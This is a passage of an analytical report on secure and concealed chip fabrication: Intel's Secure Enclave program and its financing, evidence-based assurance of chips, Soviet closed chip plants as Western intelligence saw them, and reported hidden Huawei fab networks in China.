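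Small fabs stop being cheap when they are modernized. DMEA could equip a line for $12 million by buying machines that industry no longer wanted, but its replacement fab would have cost $367 million. India plans to spend more than $500 million and will apparently stay at 180 nanometers, although some of the money may go toward expanding the site.

Used tools also limit what a fab can make, because most come from lines that industry is abandoning. A fab that relies on them stays well behind the leading edge. The plants in this group can make replacement parts, radar circuits, sensors and radiation-hardened chips, none of which need very dense circuits. The most advanced plant, at Lincoln Laboratory, works at 90 nanometers. The laboratory's brochure also lists an electron-beam tool that can write at 4 nanometers. The tool draws patterns with a moving beam instead of printing them through a mask,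 so it can make a few very fine experimental devices but is far too slow to produce thousands of modern processors.

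## Intel's Secure Enclave and classified chips at the leading edge

The Secure Enclave is a US program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies on 18A, Intel's most advanced production process. Government-owned fabs work at 90 nanometers or coarser, and GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nanometers, roughly four generations behind 18A. Because 18A is also finer than the 5-nanometer processes used for most AI chips in 2025, the program is the closest known case to secret production of modern AI chips, although the plant's existence is public.

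"18A" stands for 18 angstroms, or a nominal 1.8 nanometers. The process has two main new features. The gate that switches each transistor wraps all the way around the channel it controls, and power arrives through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front.

### Paying companies to try an unfinished process

The Secure Enclave grew out of RAMP-C (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes - Commercial), a program the Pentagon awarded to Intel in 2021. Intel had mostly made chips of its own design. The Pentagon wanted a foundry that would make chips designed by others and have enough commercial customers to make up for the military's small orders.

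Chip designers normally wait until a new process is nearly ready, since any late change can mean redoing the design. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* explains that RAMP-C covered the costs of companies willing to start early. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM ran test chips with an unfinished design kit, and Intel learned how they rated its 18A process on power, performance, area and cost. Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023. Two smaller defense suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in a third phase that began in April 2024.

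Intel (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had completed RAMP-C. It reported "validated prototypes" and presented the Secure Enclave as customers' route to volume production, but it named no customers won through the program. Tom's Hardware suggested that the defense products might be too sensitive to mention, but that doesn't explain why Intel named no commercial customers. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel stock in 2025 without committing to have Intel make its chips.

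In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A, which he did not name, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Until then Intel's fabs had mainly made Intel's own products. Five years after RAMP-C began, the commercial orders that were supposed to accompany the military ones had barely begun.

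### What the enclave consists of

Intel's Secure Enclave is an arrangement for manufacturing chips, not the protected area inside a processor that the term usually refers to in computing. Hawkins and King (2024) called the program secretive in *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military*. No official description of its layout or its cleared workforce appears to be public.

The Secure Enclave is more likely to be a set of controls around an ordinary production line, like those that IBM and GlobalFoundries adopted, than a separate cleanroom for military work. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* inferred in 2024 that a separate cleanroom would cost too much. That seems right, because a second 18A line would need its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the military's small orders would leave them idle most of the time. Tom's Hardware later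 described the enclave as a manufacturing "flow" that runs from design through fabrication to advanced packaging.

If that is accurate, a secret design could stay with one company through most of production. Intel had already worked on packaging for the Pentagon under a separate program, SHIP, which began in 2020. Fewer handovers would mean fewer people to vet and fewer shipments to guard, but also more dependence on Intel.

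Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2024 that the work is spread over several fabs in more than one state. The only site it named was in Arizona, where Intel was building Fab 52 and Fab 62, both able to run 18A. The other sites may be in New Mexico, Ohio or Oregon, where Intel has received subsidies for commercial projects.

Intel disclosed in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report required by US law, that the investment company Brookfield holds 49 percent of the venture that owns the new Arizona plants. Intel controls how the plants are used and has the right to buy every wafer. It must also keep production above a minimum or pay damages, a commitment rather like the take-or-pay contract that the government once gave IBM. The report does not connect the plants to the Secure Enclave, but their location and manufacturing process make a link likely.

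### The argument over who should pay

The Pentagon was supposed to contribute $2.5 billion but withdrew, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. That left the Commerce Department to cover the full $3.5 billion.

Congress wrote this into the department's appropriations act for 2024. The money came out of the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside to subsidize chip plants, according to a footnote in GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). About 9 percent of a fund meant mainly to revive commercial chipmaking therefore went to a program for defense and intelligence users.

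Some also worried about relying on one company, as the Pentagon had once relied on IBM. But no other American company was making chips at the leading edge, so an open competition would have had few plausible entrants.

In September 2024 Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave program. Two months later the Commerce Department completed Intel's separate commercial grant at $7.86 billion, down from a proposed $8.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware attributed the cut to the cost of the Secure Enclave. Intel still stood to gain more than it lost, since it gave up about $640 million of the commercial grant and could earn up to $3 billion from the Secure Enclave award, though that award came with obligations.

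The size of the award is not entirely clear. Congress provided $3.5 billion, Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion, and in 2025 the company put the figure at $3.2 billion. There does not seem to be a public explanation for the differences.

### The government becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid awards into a purchase of Intel stock. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9 percent. The money was made up of $5.7 billion in commercial grants and the $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave. Intel still had to provide the secure chips, so the government was due to receive both the chips and the shares for the same money.

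The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them, and Intel releases some each time it receives cash for its work on the program. Because Intel had promised to hand over these shares, it lost money on them as its stock price rose far above $20.47. It recorded a loss of $13.6 billion on them in the first half of 2026, more than four times the value of the program.

This may have weakened Intel's incentive to hurry. According to its accounts, the release of about half the shares still in escrow depends on further Secure Enclave payments. The stock closed at $65.76 on October 30, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). At that price, Intel would have given up about $3.20 in stock for each dollar it received that released those shares. The effect may be slight, because Intel has said it will meet its obligations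 and has other reasons to stay on good terms with its largest regulator and benefactor.

The stake gives the government little direct control because it is passive and carries no board seat. But the government also received warrants to buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 if Intel's ownership of its foundry business fell below 51 percent. At the October 30 price, triggering them would have cost Intel's other shareholders about $11 billion, whereas IBM faced no comparable penalty when it sold its fabs.

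Under their published terms, the warrants would not penalize Intel if it kept its fabs but stopped developing finer processes, as GlobalFoundries did. Intel has committed to volume production of its next process generation, 14A, in 2028. If it abandoned that plan, the Secure Enclave would slowly fall behind.

### What the program had produced by late 2026

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that by the end of October 2026 one new Intel fab in Arizona was running and the next was not expected to open until 2028. Intel was making its own processors in volume on its 18A process, and defense companies had designed and tested prototypes on it. There appears to be no public report that Intel has made a defense chip in volume on 18A, though a program this secretive might not announce one.

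GAO has published two reviews of the subsidies for chip plants, and both leave out the Secure Enclave, apart from a footnote in the second that gives the program's budget and purpose. The first, *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), lists 40 projects, with the sums awarded, locations and expected completion dates.

The best public evidence of progress comes from Intel's reports to its shareholders. Intel released 13 million shares from escrow in the first half of 2026 and had 143 million left. At $20.47 a share, it had apparently received about $270 million in those six months and was still owed roughly $2.9 billion. The two amounts add up to almost exactly the $3.2 billion award, which suggests that the method is sound. More than 90 percent of the award was therefore still unpaid in mid-2026, nearly two years after it was made.

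Those payments show that Intel had done some of the work, but the milestones aren't public. They could cover secure computer systems, staff training or building changes as easily as finished wafers.

Intel's sales also suggest that defense production was small. In the second quarter of 2026, its foundry business took in $293 million from outside customers. That total probably includes the $181 million Intel recorded that quarter for making wafers for Altera, a chip company it used to own outright, which would leave about $112 million from all other outside customers. This is only a rough ceiling on defense income, because Intel may record Secure Enclave income elsewhere.

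Intel (2026) mentioned the Secure Enclave in its third-quarter results, in a line about the completion of RAMP-C, and reported no deliveries.

A secret program run through a listed company leaves public traces that one run inside a ministry doesn't have to leave. Anyone can use these figures to estimate how fast the US government is paying for its most advanced classified chips, although none of them identifies a design or a user.

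### The award beside the cost of the plant

By June 2026, the venture that owns the new Arizona plants had $13.8 billion of equipment and buildings in service and another $6.0 billion under construction. The $3.2 billion award equals about 16 percent of that $19.8 billion total. The true share must be lower, since the plants are unfinished and the award also covers other sites and kinds of work.

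This is close to the share the government pays toward ordinary commercial plants, but here it also hopes to get a secure production line. GAO found that CHIPS Act awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2 percent. Without adjusting for inflation, the award is nearly twice the $1.7 billion that the NSA would have needed to upgrade its own fab two decades ago, but it buys access to a far more advanced process.

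The arrangement works only if somebody else pays for the rest of the plant. At Intel, that money comes from sales of the company's own processors, from Brookfield and from Intel's shareholders, because the foundry has so few outside customers. The foundry lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.9 billion in the third, when Intel was also cutting the cost of 18A by 40 percent, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). Together, these losses exceeded the entire Secure Enclave award.

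Intel gets more money from general subsidies than from the secure program. In the first half of 2026 it recorded $678 million from a federal tax credit for chip plants, about two and a half times what it appears to have received from Secure Enclave.

### Testing the chip instead of clearing the fab

The Pentagon could also buy chips from fabs whose staff have no clearances and look for evidence that the chips are safe, an approach called evidence-based assurance. It can examine production records, check each chip's speed and power use for anything unusual, or take samples apart layer by layer and compare images of the circuits with the original design.

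Pentagon policy now allows both approaches. The Potomac Institute reports that a February 2024 update required programs to get approval from the head of their service or agency before buying chips from a supplier that wasn't trusted. In 2025 a new rule, DoD Instruction 5200.50, required evidence-based assurance in decisions about microelectronics. It is mainly meant to give the department more ways to manage risk, especially where no trusted supplier is available.

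The practical case for this is strong. TSMC and Samsung have US subsidies for a total of seven projects, and the Commerce Department expects the US share of leading-edge logic production to rise from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. If the Pentagon could buy from any of these fabs, it would depend less on Intel and would not have to ask a company to reorganize its workforce for a tiny order.

Testing can also catch problems that clearances miss. A vetted employee may take a bribe, or a designer may unknowingly use a circuit block that somebody has altered. Background checks on the fab's staff can't prevent the second problem, but a close examination of the chip might reveal it.

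Tests may miss sabotage, as the Defense Science Board warned in 2005. Imaging has improved since then, but chips have become much harder to examine because billions of components are packed into a much smaller space. Dissection also destroys the chip, so a laboratory can dissect only a sample. If a fab altered only a few wafers, the laboratory could examine several unaltered chips and approve the rest, including the altered ones.

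Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement could use similar methods to check that the chips from a declared fab match their declared designs. Sampling would be harder for them than for the Pentagon, because the owner of an unreported batch would never send it to the laboratory.

Testing a finished chip also cannot show whether the fab kept a copy of the design. An uncleared fab receives the full layout, so a classified circuit is exposed before the first wafer is made. Programmable chips avoid this problem, but they are bulkier and use more power. Testing also cannot maintain the supply of chips if a war or a blockade cuts off a foreign supplier.

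Evidence-based assurance is therefore most useful for chips that must not be tampered with but need not be secret. It would not help a state hide a large order of AI chips, because the fab's owner would know how many chips it made and where it sent them.

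## Soviet closed chip plants and what Western intelligence knew of them

From the early 1960s the Soviet Union built a large chip industry, much of it for the military, and kept most of the details secret. It published nothing like the budgets, audits and company accounts that describe American secure fabs, so the CIA had to study Soviet fabs through technical articles, finished computers, the country's purchases of foreign machines and eventually the papers of a KGB officer. The CIA's declassified reports show that it knew the industry existed and had a fair idea of its weaknesses, but could not tell how many working chips the fabs produced.

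### Zelenograd

The industry's center was Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow. In March 1958 the Soviet government decided to build it as a model satellite town, according to Vysokovskii (1995). Alexander Shokin, who ran the state electronics industry, later won Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's support for making chips there, and a decree of August 1962 established a national center of microelectronics in the town. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, is an insider's account, since one of them worked for Angstrem, a Zelenograd chipmaker.

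The center combined research institutes with pilot plants such as Angstrem and Mikron, which made the first batches of new chips. Factories in other cities, such as Kiev, Minsk and Riga, were supposed to handle mass production. Angstrem also passed its processes to factories in Eastern Europe, according to *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR*, an article on the hobbyist website CPU Shack.

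By early 1971 the center employed 12,800 people. In 1976 the government turned it into a group of 39 enterprises in several cities, with almost 80,000 employees. That is about 120 times the staff of Sandia's MESA complex, although many of the 80,000 did research or made materials and machinery.

Under the 1962 decree, the center was to serve both defense and the civilian economy. Its first director, Fyodor Lukin, had been chief engineer of KB-1, a military design bureau. The Los Angeles Times article *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley* describes Zelenograd as a defense industry town until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

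Soviet military plants and institutes often had numbers instead of descriptive names. The institute that developed the country's first planar chips, the type that became standard worldwide, was called NII-35, according to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). Many factories went by a post-box number, which did not reveal what they made. The authorities generally kept foreigners out of Zelenograd. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, calls the whole country a "denied area", where ordinary spying was so difficult that the CIA relied mainly on technical means.

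CIA analysts could sometimes match a closed plant's code name, a post-box number, to its buildings. The agency's *Dnepropetrovsk Missile Development and Production Center*, a study based on aerial or satellite photographs, identifies three missile plants by their post-box numbers and lists several "suspect" test sites in other cities. A chip plant is harder to recognize from above than a rocket test stand because it looks much like other light industry.

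The Soviet government also showed off some of the results. In 1964 a Zelenograd institute director took a radio only 43 millimeters long to a congress in the United States, and shops in France and Britain sold the same model. In the early 1970s another director visited Motorola, the American electronics company, to show its engineers his chips. The government therefore hid the industry's output and military customers but not its existence.

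### Counting chips plant by plant

The CIA was studying individual semiconductor plants in the Soviet Union before the country made chips. *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR*, an early CIA report on transistors and diodes, has a section on these plants. The agency later used the same approach for integrated circuits. *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974), a CIA memorandum for US export-control officials, adds up estimates for each plant to get a national total. The total for 1972 was 45 million monolithic circuits, each made on a single piece of silicon, and 40 million simpler hybrid circuits, which combine separate parts on a small base.

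The analysts doubted their own total of 85 million circuits. They had almost no information on yields and thought it nearly impossible to estimate how many of the circuits worked. They suspected that only a fraction did, because they could not see who would use so many. They estimated that civilian products needed 8 million at most. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) had put Soviet output at only about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States, and the models in production still used transistors. Military demand seemed small too, since some fairly new equipment contained transistors or even vacuum tubes.

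There was also direct evidence of poor quality. The makers of the R-20 computer had to strip parts from three machines on the production line to get another one working. The released memorandum does not identify the source of this report.

The missing users could have meant that most chips were faulty, that the analysts had overestimated what the plants made, or that they had underestimated military demand. The CIA preferred the first explanation, and the R-20 supports it. But the Soviet government guarded military demand more closely than any other part of the calculation, so the analysts could not rule out that they had underestimated it.

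American agencies also read what Soviet engineers published. The US Air Force translated parts of a Soviet text by Fedorda (1979), in *Semiconductor Producing Industry in the USSR*. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation office, published *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1981), which includes Soviet articles on integrated circuits and on keeping them reliable in production. These publications show what engineers were working on, but factories might not have been making it. In a report on Soviet electronic instruments, the CIA warned that those listed in catalogs were not necessarily easy to get, because the military and other favored users came first.

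Attempts to buy foreign equipment were a useful check on such claims. East Germany said in 1974 that it made fairly advanced machines for chip production. The CIA was skeptical, partly because East Germany was trying to buy many of the same machines from the West.

### Foreign machines and the Farewell papers

Western governments restricted sales of chip-making equipment to communist countries through a joint committee called COCOM. The CIA knew by the mid-1970s that Soviet buyers were getting around the controls. Its 1974 memorandum noted that much of the communist countries' capacity to test chips came from illegally acquired Western machines. The full title of the CIA's *USSR Seeks to Build Advanced Semiconductor Industry* (1976) mentions "embargoed" Western machinery.

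The agency was much slower to see how organized the effort was. Weiss was a White House official in the early 1970s, and he recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that he and a few colleagues suspected Moscow had a master plan for acquiring Western technology. Intelligence officials replied that there was "no evidence" and that they had no sources. Weiss complained that they had forgotten that a lack of evidence did not make the suspicion false.

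The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He evaluated the technology that KGB officers collected abroad. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes an earlier link to the French counterintelligence service through a man named Prévost, who had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Vetrov photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which France shared with the United States.

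The papers included lists of what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted. According to Weiss, its officers had met two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests they received, and semiconductors were among the main Western losses. For studying Soviet fabs, the unmet requests were at least as useful as the met ones, because they pointed to things the fabs could neither make nor buy.

The fullest public account of the chip equipment came four years later, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It updated a CIA report that the Congressional Research Service (1982) had reprinted. The 1985 paper does not name Vetrov, but it reproduces Soviet requests and describes internal evaluations of the kind he handled, so his documents were probably an important source.

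The paper describes two Soviet programs, one of which sought single items to copy. In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet agents got one, and engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred person-years of work. The request is consistent with the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, which also found that the country lagged in test equipment.

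The other program bought machines in bulk for production lines, often through dummy companies and false export papers. In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow silicon, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add impurities to wafers. They also got 10 machines for aligning masks and three chip testers. The next year they bought another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces. Over about a decade they acquired more than 2,500 major machines, covering every stage of production, though some were not under export controls.

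Soviet factories also depended on foreign materials and parts. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of silicon from the West. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that traders might be shipping as many as 100 million finished circuits a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which is more than the CIA's estimate of total Soviet circuit production in 1972.

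The purchases gave American analysts a good picture of what Soviet production lacked, but less information about where the machines went. The Defense Department knew that the Soviet Union had almost finished its buildings for military chip production and was equipping many of them with Western machines, but the published paper does not name the plants. False customers and intermediaries would have made it hard to trace individual machines to specific buildings, and the classified evidence may have been no more specific.

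The United States also used the KGB's lists against the Soviet Union. Weiss writes that the CIA planted altered products, including faulty computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment. He proposed the operation, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Still, a secret fab that relied on smuggled machines would face the same danger, because any of its suppliers might be working for another government.

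### How far behind the fabs were

By 1987 the CIA was describing a major Soviet industry that specialized in military chips. The agency's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) judged that the industry's yields and quality were far below Western levels, and cited an estimate that American processes and equipment would produce more than ten times as many chips in the same factory floor space. Here too, the agency seems to have known more about the plants' size than about their output.

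Most writers compared the technology by memory capacity, which increases as features shrink, or simply in years. Their estimates of the lag differ widely.

| Source | Period | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1987 | At least 3–4 years in series production |
| Malashevich and Malashevich | 1964–1980 | 0–3 years in development at Zelenograd |
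| Roald Sagdeev, a Gorbachev adviser, cited by Weiss | Written in 1994 | 15 years in computers and microelectronics |

The Zelenograd figure depends partly on memory chips. Intel introduced a 4-kilobit chip in 1974, and Angstrem followed in 1975. Angstrem was again about a year behind with its 16-kilobit chip, but the Malasheviches say that both companies brought out 64-kilobit chips in 1979. Such chips generally had features about 3 microns (3,000 nanometers) wide.

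Yet in 1987, eight years later, the CIA reported that Soviet plants were still trying to improve low yields on 64-kilobit chips and had only begun series production of 256-kilobit chips. Both accounts could be true, because a pilot plant can make a new chip in small numbers years before factories can make it cheaply and reliably. The CIA also noted that the Soviet military often used chips that were still prototypes, while the American military usually waited for full production, so Soviet weapons may have been less far behind than Soviet factories.

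The American estimates and the Russian history disagree more seriously about whether the gap was growing. The Defense Department thought Western machines had helped the Soviet Union catch up between the mid-1970s and 1985. The Malasheviches write that Zelenograd kept pace until about 1980 and then fell behind. In their account, the country could not afford enough large factories, so the pilot plants had to take on mass production, which left them less time to develop new processes.

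Each side had reason to favor its own version, since the Defense Department was arguing for tighter export controls and one of the Malasheviches worked in the industry they were writing about. Sagdeev's figure fits better with a decline, but he was judging computers as well as chips. The most reliable part of the CIA's assessment is that the Soviet Union had trouble producing chips in quantity, because all the accounts agree on it.

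The Malasheviches also play down the foreign machines, writing that Soviet agents obtained only "scanty quantities" of equipment, mostly to examine, and that Soviet industry had to develop and reproduce everything itself. This is hard to reconcile with 99 diffusion furnaces in a single year. The American counts are detailed enough to take seriously, and much of the equipment may have gone to factories outside Zelenograd.

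It is less clear how much Soviet engineers copied. CPU Shack quotes Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which Shokin orders engineers to copy an American chip "one-for-one" within three months. The CIA believed that copying an American chip and starting pilot production took at least three years. The Malasheviches accept that engineers sometimes copied samples, but say exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment were different. If their dates for the memory chips are right, either the CIA's minimum was too long or Angstrem's engineers did more of their own design work than the agency thought.

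American officials also seem to have exaggerated the role of two American defectors. Weiss writes that two former members of the Rosenberg spy ring set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. They were Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, engineers who ran a design bureau in Leningrad under Russian names. The Malasheviches credit Shokin and his colleagues instead. They describe Sarant as a useful ally who impressed Khrushchev with a small computer, then lost interest when he was not made director of the new center. One former Zelenograd director said that Sarant had no technical influence, but another said that equipment designs from his bureau had saved two or three years.

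The CIA's estimate of 85 million circuits in 1972 is the hardest to check. The Malasheviches give no national total. Mikron's deputy director told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that his plant alone made 250 million chips a year, but that was 24 years later, when the plant exported most of its production.

### Finding one more plant

The CIA could judge the Soviet chip industry fairly well without knowing about every plant. A few defective computers and a list of purchases were enough to show that production was in trouble. But these methods were poorly suited to finding a particular hidden fab.

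If the agency had missed a plant that made 2 million circuits in 1972, the plant's output would have added a little over 2 percent to an estimate of Soviet production that the analysts already thought might be several times too high. The analysts could not have found the plant by comparing production with demand, because they could not account for most of the chips they already believed the country was making.

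Counting machines would not have been precise enough either. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the number of major machines acquired at "more than 2,500" in one place and at least "several thousand" in another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's research fab has a little over 100 machines, so the difference between the two figures could have equipped several fabs of that size. The Soviet Union also made some of its own equipment, which no count of imports would have included.

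An insider could have revealed a hidden plant, but the United States could not count on having such a source. Vetrov volunteered. He evaluated stolen technology for all of Soviet industry, but he might never have come across a small fab that bought nothing through the KGB. His access was also brief. He was in prison soon after the Americans received his papers, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

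The Soviet Union had not promised to declare its fabs, so American agencies had no declared list to check. Historians could test how complete the CIA's knowledge was by comparing its plant-by-plant estimates for 1972 with Russian records. The agency has released the national totals from the 1974 memorandum, but not the figures for individual plants, and it withheld the two pages that follow the table of totals.

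## Concealed chip projects reported in China

The main recent reports of hidden chip-making concern China. Since 2023, an American trade group and several news organizations have described two large projects whose backers seem to have concealed who owned them or what they were for. One is a network of fabs that Huawei, the phone and telecoms equipment maker, reportedly controls under other companies' names. The other is a prototype lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city.

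The Chinese state has reportedly paid for much of the work on these projects, which makes them the closest recent parallel to an undeclared fab. But companies run most of the sites, so these are not government fabs in the way the NSA's plant was.

The evidence for these projects is much weaker than for the American plants. Nobody has published an audit or a budget, and most of the important claims come from reporters' anonymous sources. Huawei denies some of these claims, and the Chinese authorities did not answer questions about the lithography machine.

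### Fabs in other companies' names

Huawei designs chips but had no experience making them when the United States began to restrict its supplies. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on an export control list, so American firms need a license to sell to it. In 2020 the government added wider controls, which relied on American dominance in some chip-making tools and design software.

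By November 2020, reporters knew of a plan for a Chinese plant that could supply Huawei with chips. According to the Los Angeles Times (2020), the plant would start with experiments at 45 nanometers, a node that leading chipmakers had adopted 15 years earlier. Huawei wanted 28-nanometer chips by the end of 2021. Huawei's search for a domestic source of chips was therefore public before anyone accused it of hiding plants.

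The accusation came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a Washington trade group. It did not publish its findings, but a presentation to its members reached Bloomberg, according to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023). The association believed that Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, and that it had bought at least two existing plants and was building three others. It estimated the state funding at $30 billion, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023). That is more than nine times what the US government awarded Intel for the Secure Enclave.

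According to Mobile World Live, the association also told Bloomberg that Huawei had registered the plants under other companies' names, which could let it buy American equipment indirectly. The association was not a neutral source, since members such as Intel and Samsung had an interest in how strictly Washington enforced its controls. But ASML was also a member, so the group may have known a good deal about who was buying chipmaking machines in China.

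Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* listed the five plants in the presentation.

| Company | Reported products |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen Pensun Technology (PST) | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nanometers |
| Fujian Jinhua (former plant) | Standard memory chips |
| SwaySure | Memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearable devices |
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Image sensors and radio chips |
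| Qingdao Si'En | Microcontrollers at 28 to 180 nanometers, and power electronics |

The most advanced node on the list was 28 nanometers, several generations behind the AI chips of the time. If the list was accurate and complete, Huawei was mainly replacing ordinary parts it could no longer buy freely.

American officials had noticed at least one of these plants before the presentation leaked, and they put Pengxinwei on the export control list in 2022. Some outside contractors also knew about the site. A subsidiary of Topco Scientific, a Taiwanese company, had a contract to handle Pengxinwei's waste water, according to Mobile World Live. A Topco representative told Bloomberg that the contract predated the listing and did not involve chip equipment or materials. A waste water contractor may still learn a lot about a fab's size, since water use rises with the number of wafers.

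### Satellite images of Shenzhen

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on three large chip plants in Guanlan, a part of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. The newspaper compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, which showed the buildings going up. It also relied on visits to the area and unnamed people close to the manufacturers, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

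The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* noted that two of the three plants officially belonged to other companies. These were SwaySure, the memory maker on the 2023 list, and SiCarrier, which makes chip-production equipment. According to Sinocities, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was believed to run the third plant itself and to make 7-nanometer phone processors and AI chips there. This claim was much more serious than the 2023 one because it concerned AI chips at an advanced node.

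The satellite images showed that the plants existed and roughly when construction began, but not who would run them, and analysts could disagree about whose they were. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, cited sources who thought the plant identified as Huawei's probably belonged to a company it calls SWX, apparently SwaySure. It also cited a satellite analysis by The Elec, a Korean publication, which suggested that SWX ran three fabs, one of them reportedly using only Chinese tools from SiCarrier.

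Sources conflict on SiCarrier's ties to Huawei. The Chinese corporate registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company that belongs to the city of Shenzhen. But according to Sinocities, the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes SiCarrier as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory. Huawei has denied any affiliation.

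The registry entry may be accurate, since a city can own all the shares in a company while Huawei provides the engineers, chooses the products and takes the output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believes something similar is happening. It wrote that SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion, and that the money was going into fabs dedicated to Huawei and staffed by Huawei employees. It thought the fabs' combined production could soon exceed that of SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. This is weak evidence of the fabs' actual capacity, because it was a forecast and the owners had not confirmed what the plants made.

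### What Huawei hid, and for how long

Huawei and its partners apparently hid who controlled the plants and who would receive the chips, and they were vague about the plants' capability. They did not hide that the plants existed, and the designs were partly public because Huawei sells the products. The NSA did nearly the opposite at Fort Meade, where it named the owner and kept the designs secret.

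If the association was right that Huawei entered chip production in 2022, the overall arrangement stayed out of the news for about a year. The supposed 7-nanometer plant went unreported for longer, until the Financial Times identified it about three years after construction began. The dates of these public reports don't show when intelligence agencies found out.

Huawei's partners needed this disguise only until foreign suppliers had delivered and installed the machines. A fab can run for years after that, although it still needs spare parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its own fabs and others to copy. If many of those purchases went through companies that were not yet on the American list, the disguise had largely served its purpose before anyone exposed it.

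Hiding a fab's owner would be less useful under an agreement that required states to declare every advanced fab, because inspectors could visit the building whoever was listed as its owner. Hiding the owner would help more if the agreement covered only particular companies, or if a state claimed that a plant made sensors and nobody checked.

### What later reports changed

The best test of the claim about 7-nanometer chips came in December 2025, when the research firm TechInsights analyzed the main processor of Huawei's new Mate 80 Pro Max phone. It found that SMIC had made the chip on the most advanced process yet seen from a Chinese fab, according to Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Huawei was therefore still buying its best phone processor from a well-known foundry two and a half years after the industry association's warning. Its own lines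 might have been making other chips or still starting up. A similar analysis of the Mate 90 series, which Huawei launched in October 2026, could show whether SMIC still makes Huawei's best phone processor.

Huawei has meanwhile become more open about its AI chips. In September 2026 it announced release dates as far ahead as 2029, and The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that the company still faced production bottlenecks. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's AI chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders can use an order that large to estimate a rough minimum for production, even if they don't know which fab made the chips. They couldn't do this if a state kept both the fab and the data center secret.

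The memory plants are also still in dispute. In July 2026, Li wrote in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building a memory fab for 300-millimeter wafers in Shenzhen. This fits the association's warning three years earlier, which named SwaySure. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, so controlling such a plant would remove one of Huawei's dependencies on outside suppliers.

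Later that month, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reported that the alleged network had at least 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denied that the network existed. The article adds little independent evidence because its main source was a technology site that had drawn on press reports and analysts' posts. DIGITIMES had counted nine fabs at three companies (five at Si'En and two each at Pengxinwei and Pensun), excluding the three that SWX was thought to run. The totals probably differ because the writers included different companies, and perhaps because some counted unfinished buildings.

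Publicly available evidence does not appear to settle who runs the disputed Guanlan plant or how many working chips it makes. The basic claim is still credible enough to take seriously, since the trade group, journalists, analysts and the US government all link several of the same companies to Huawei. But they may have relied on some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

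### A toolmaker without a website

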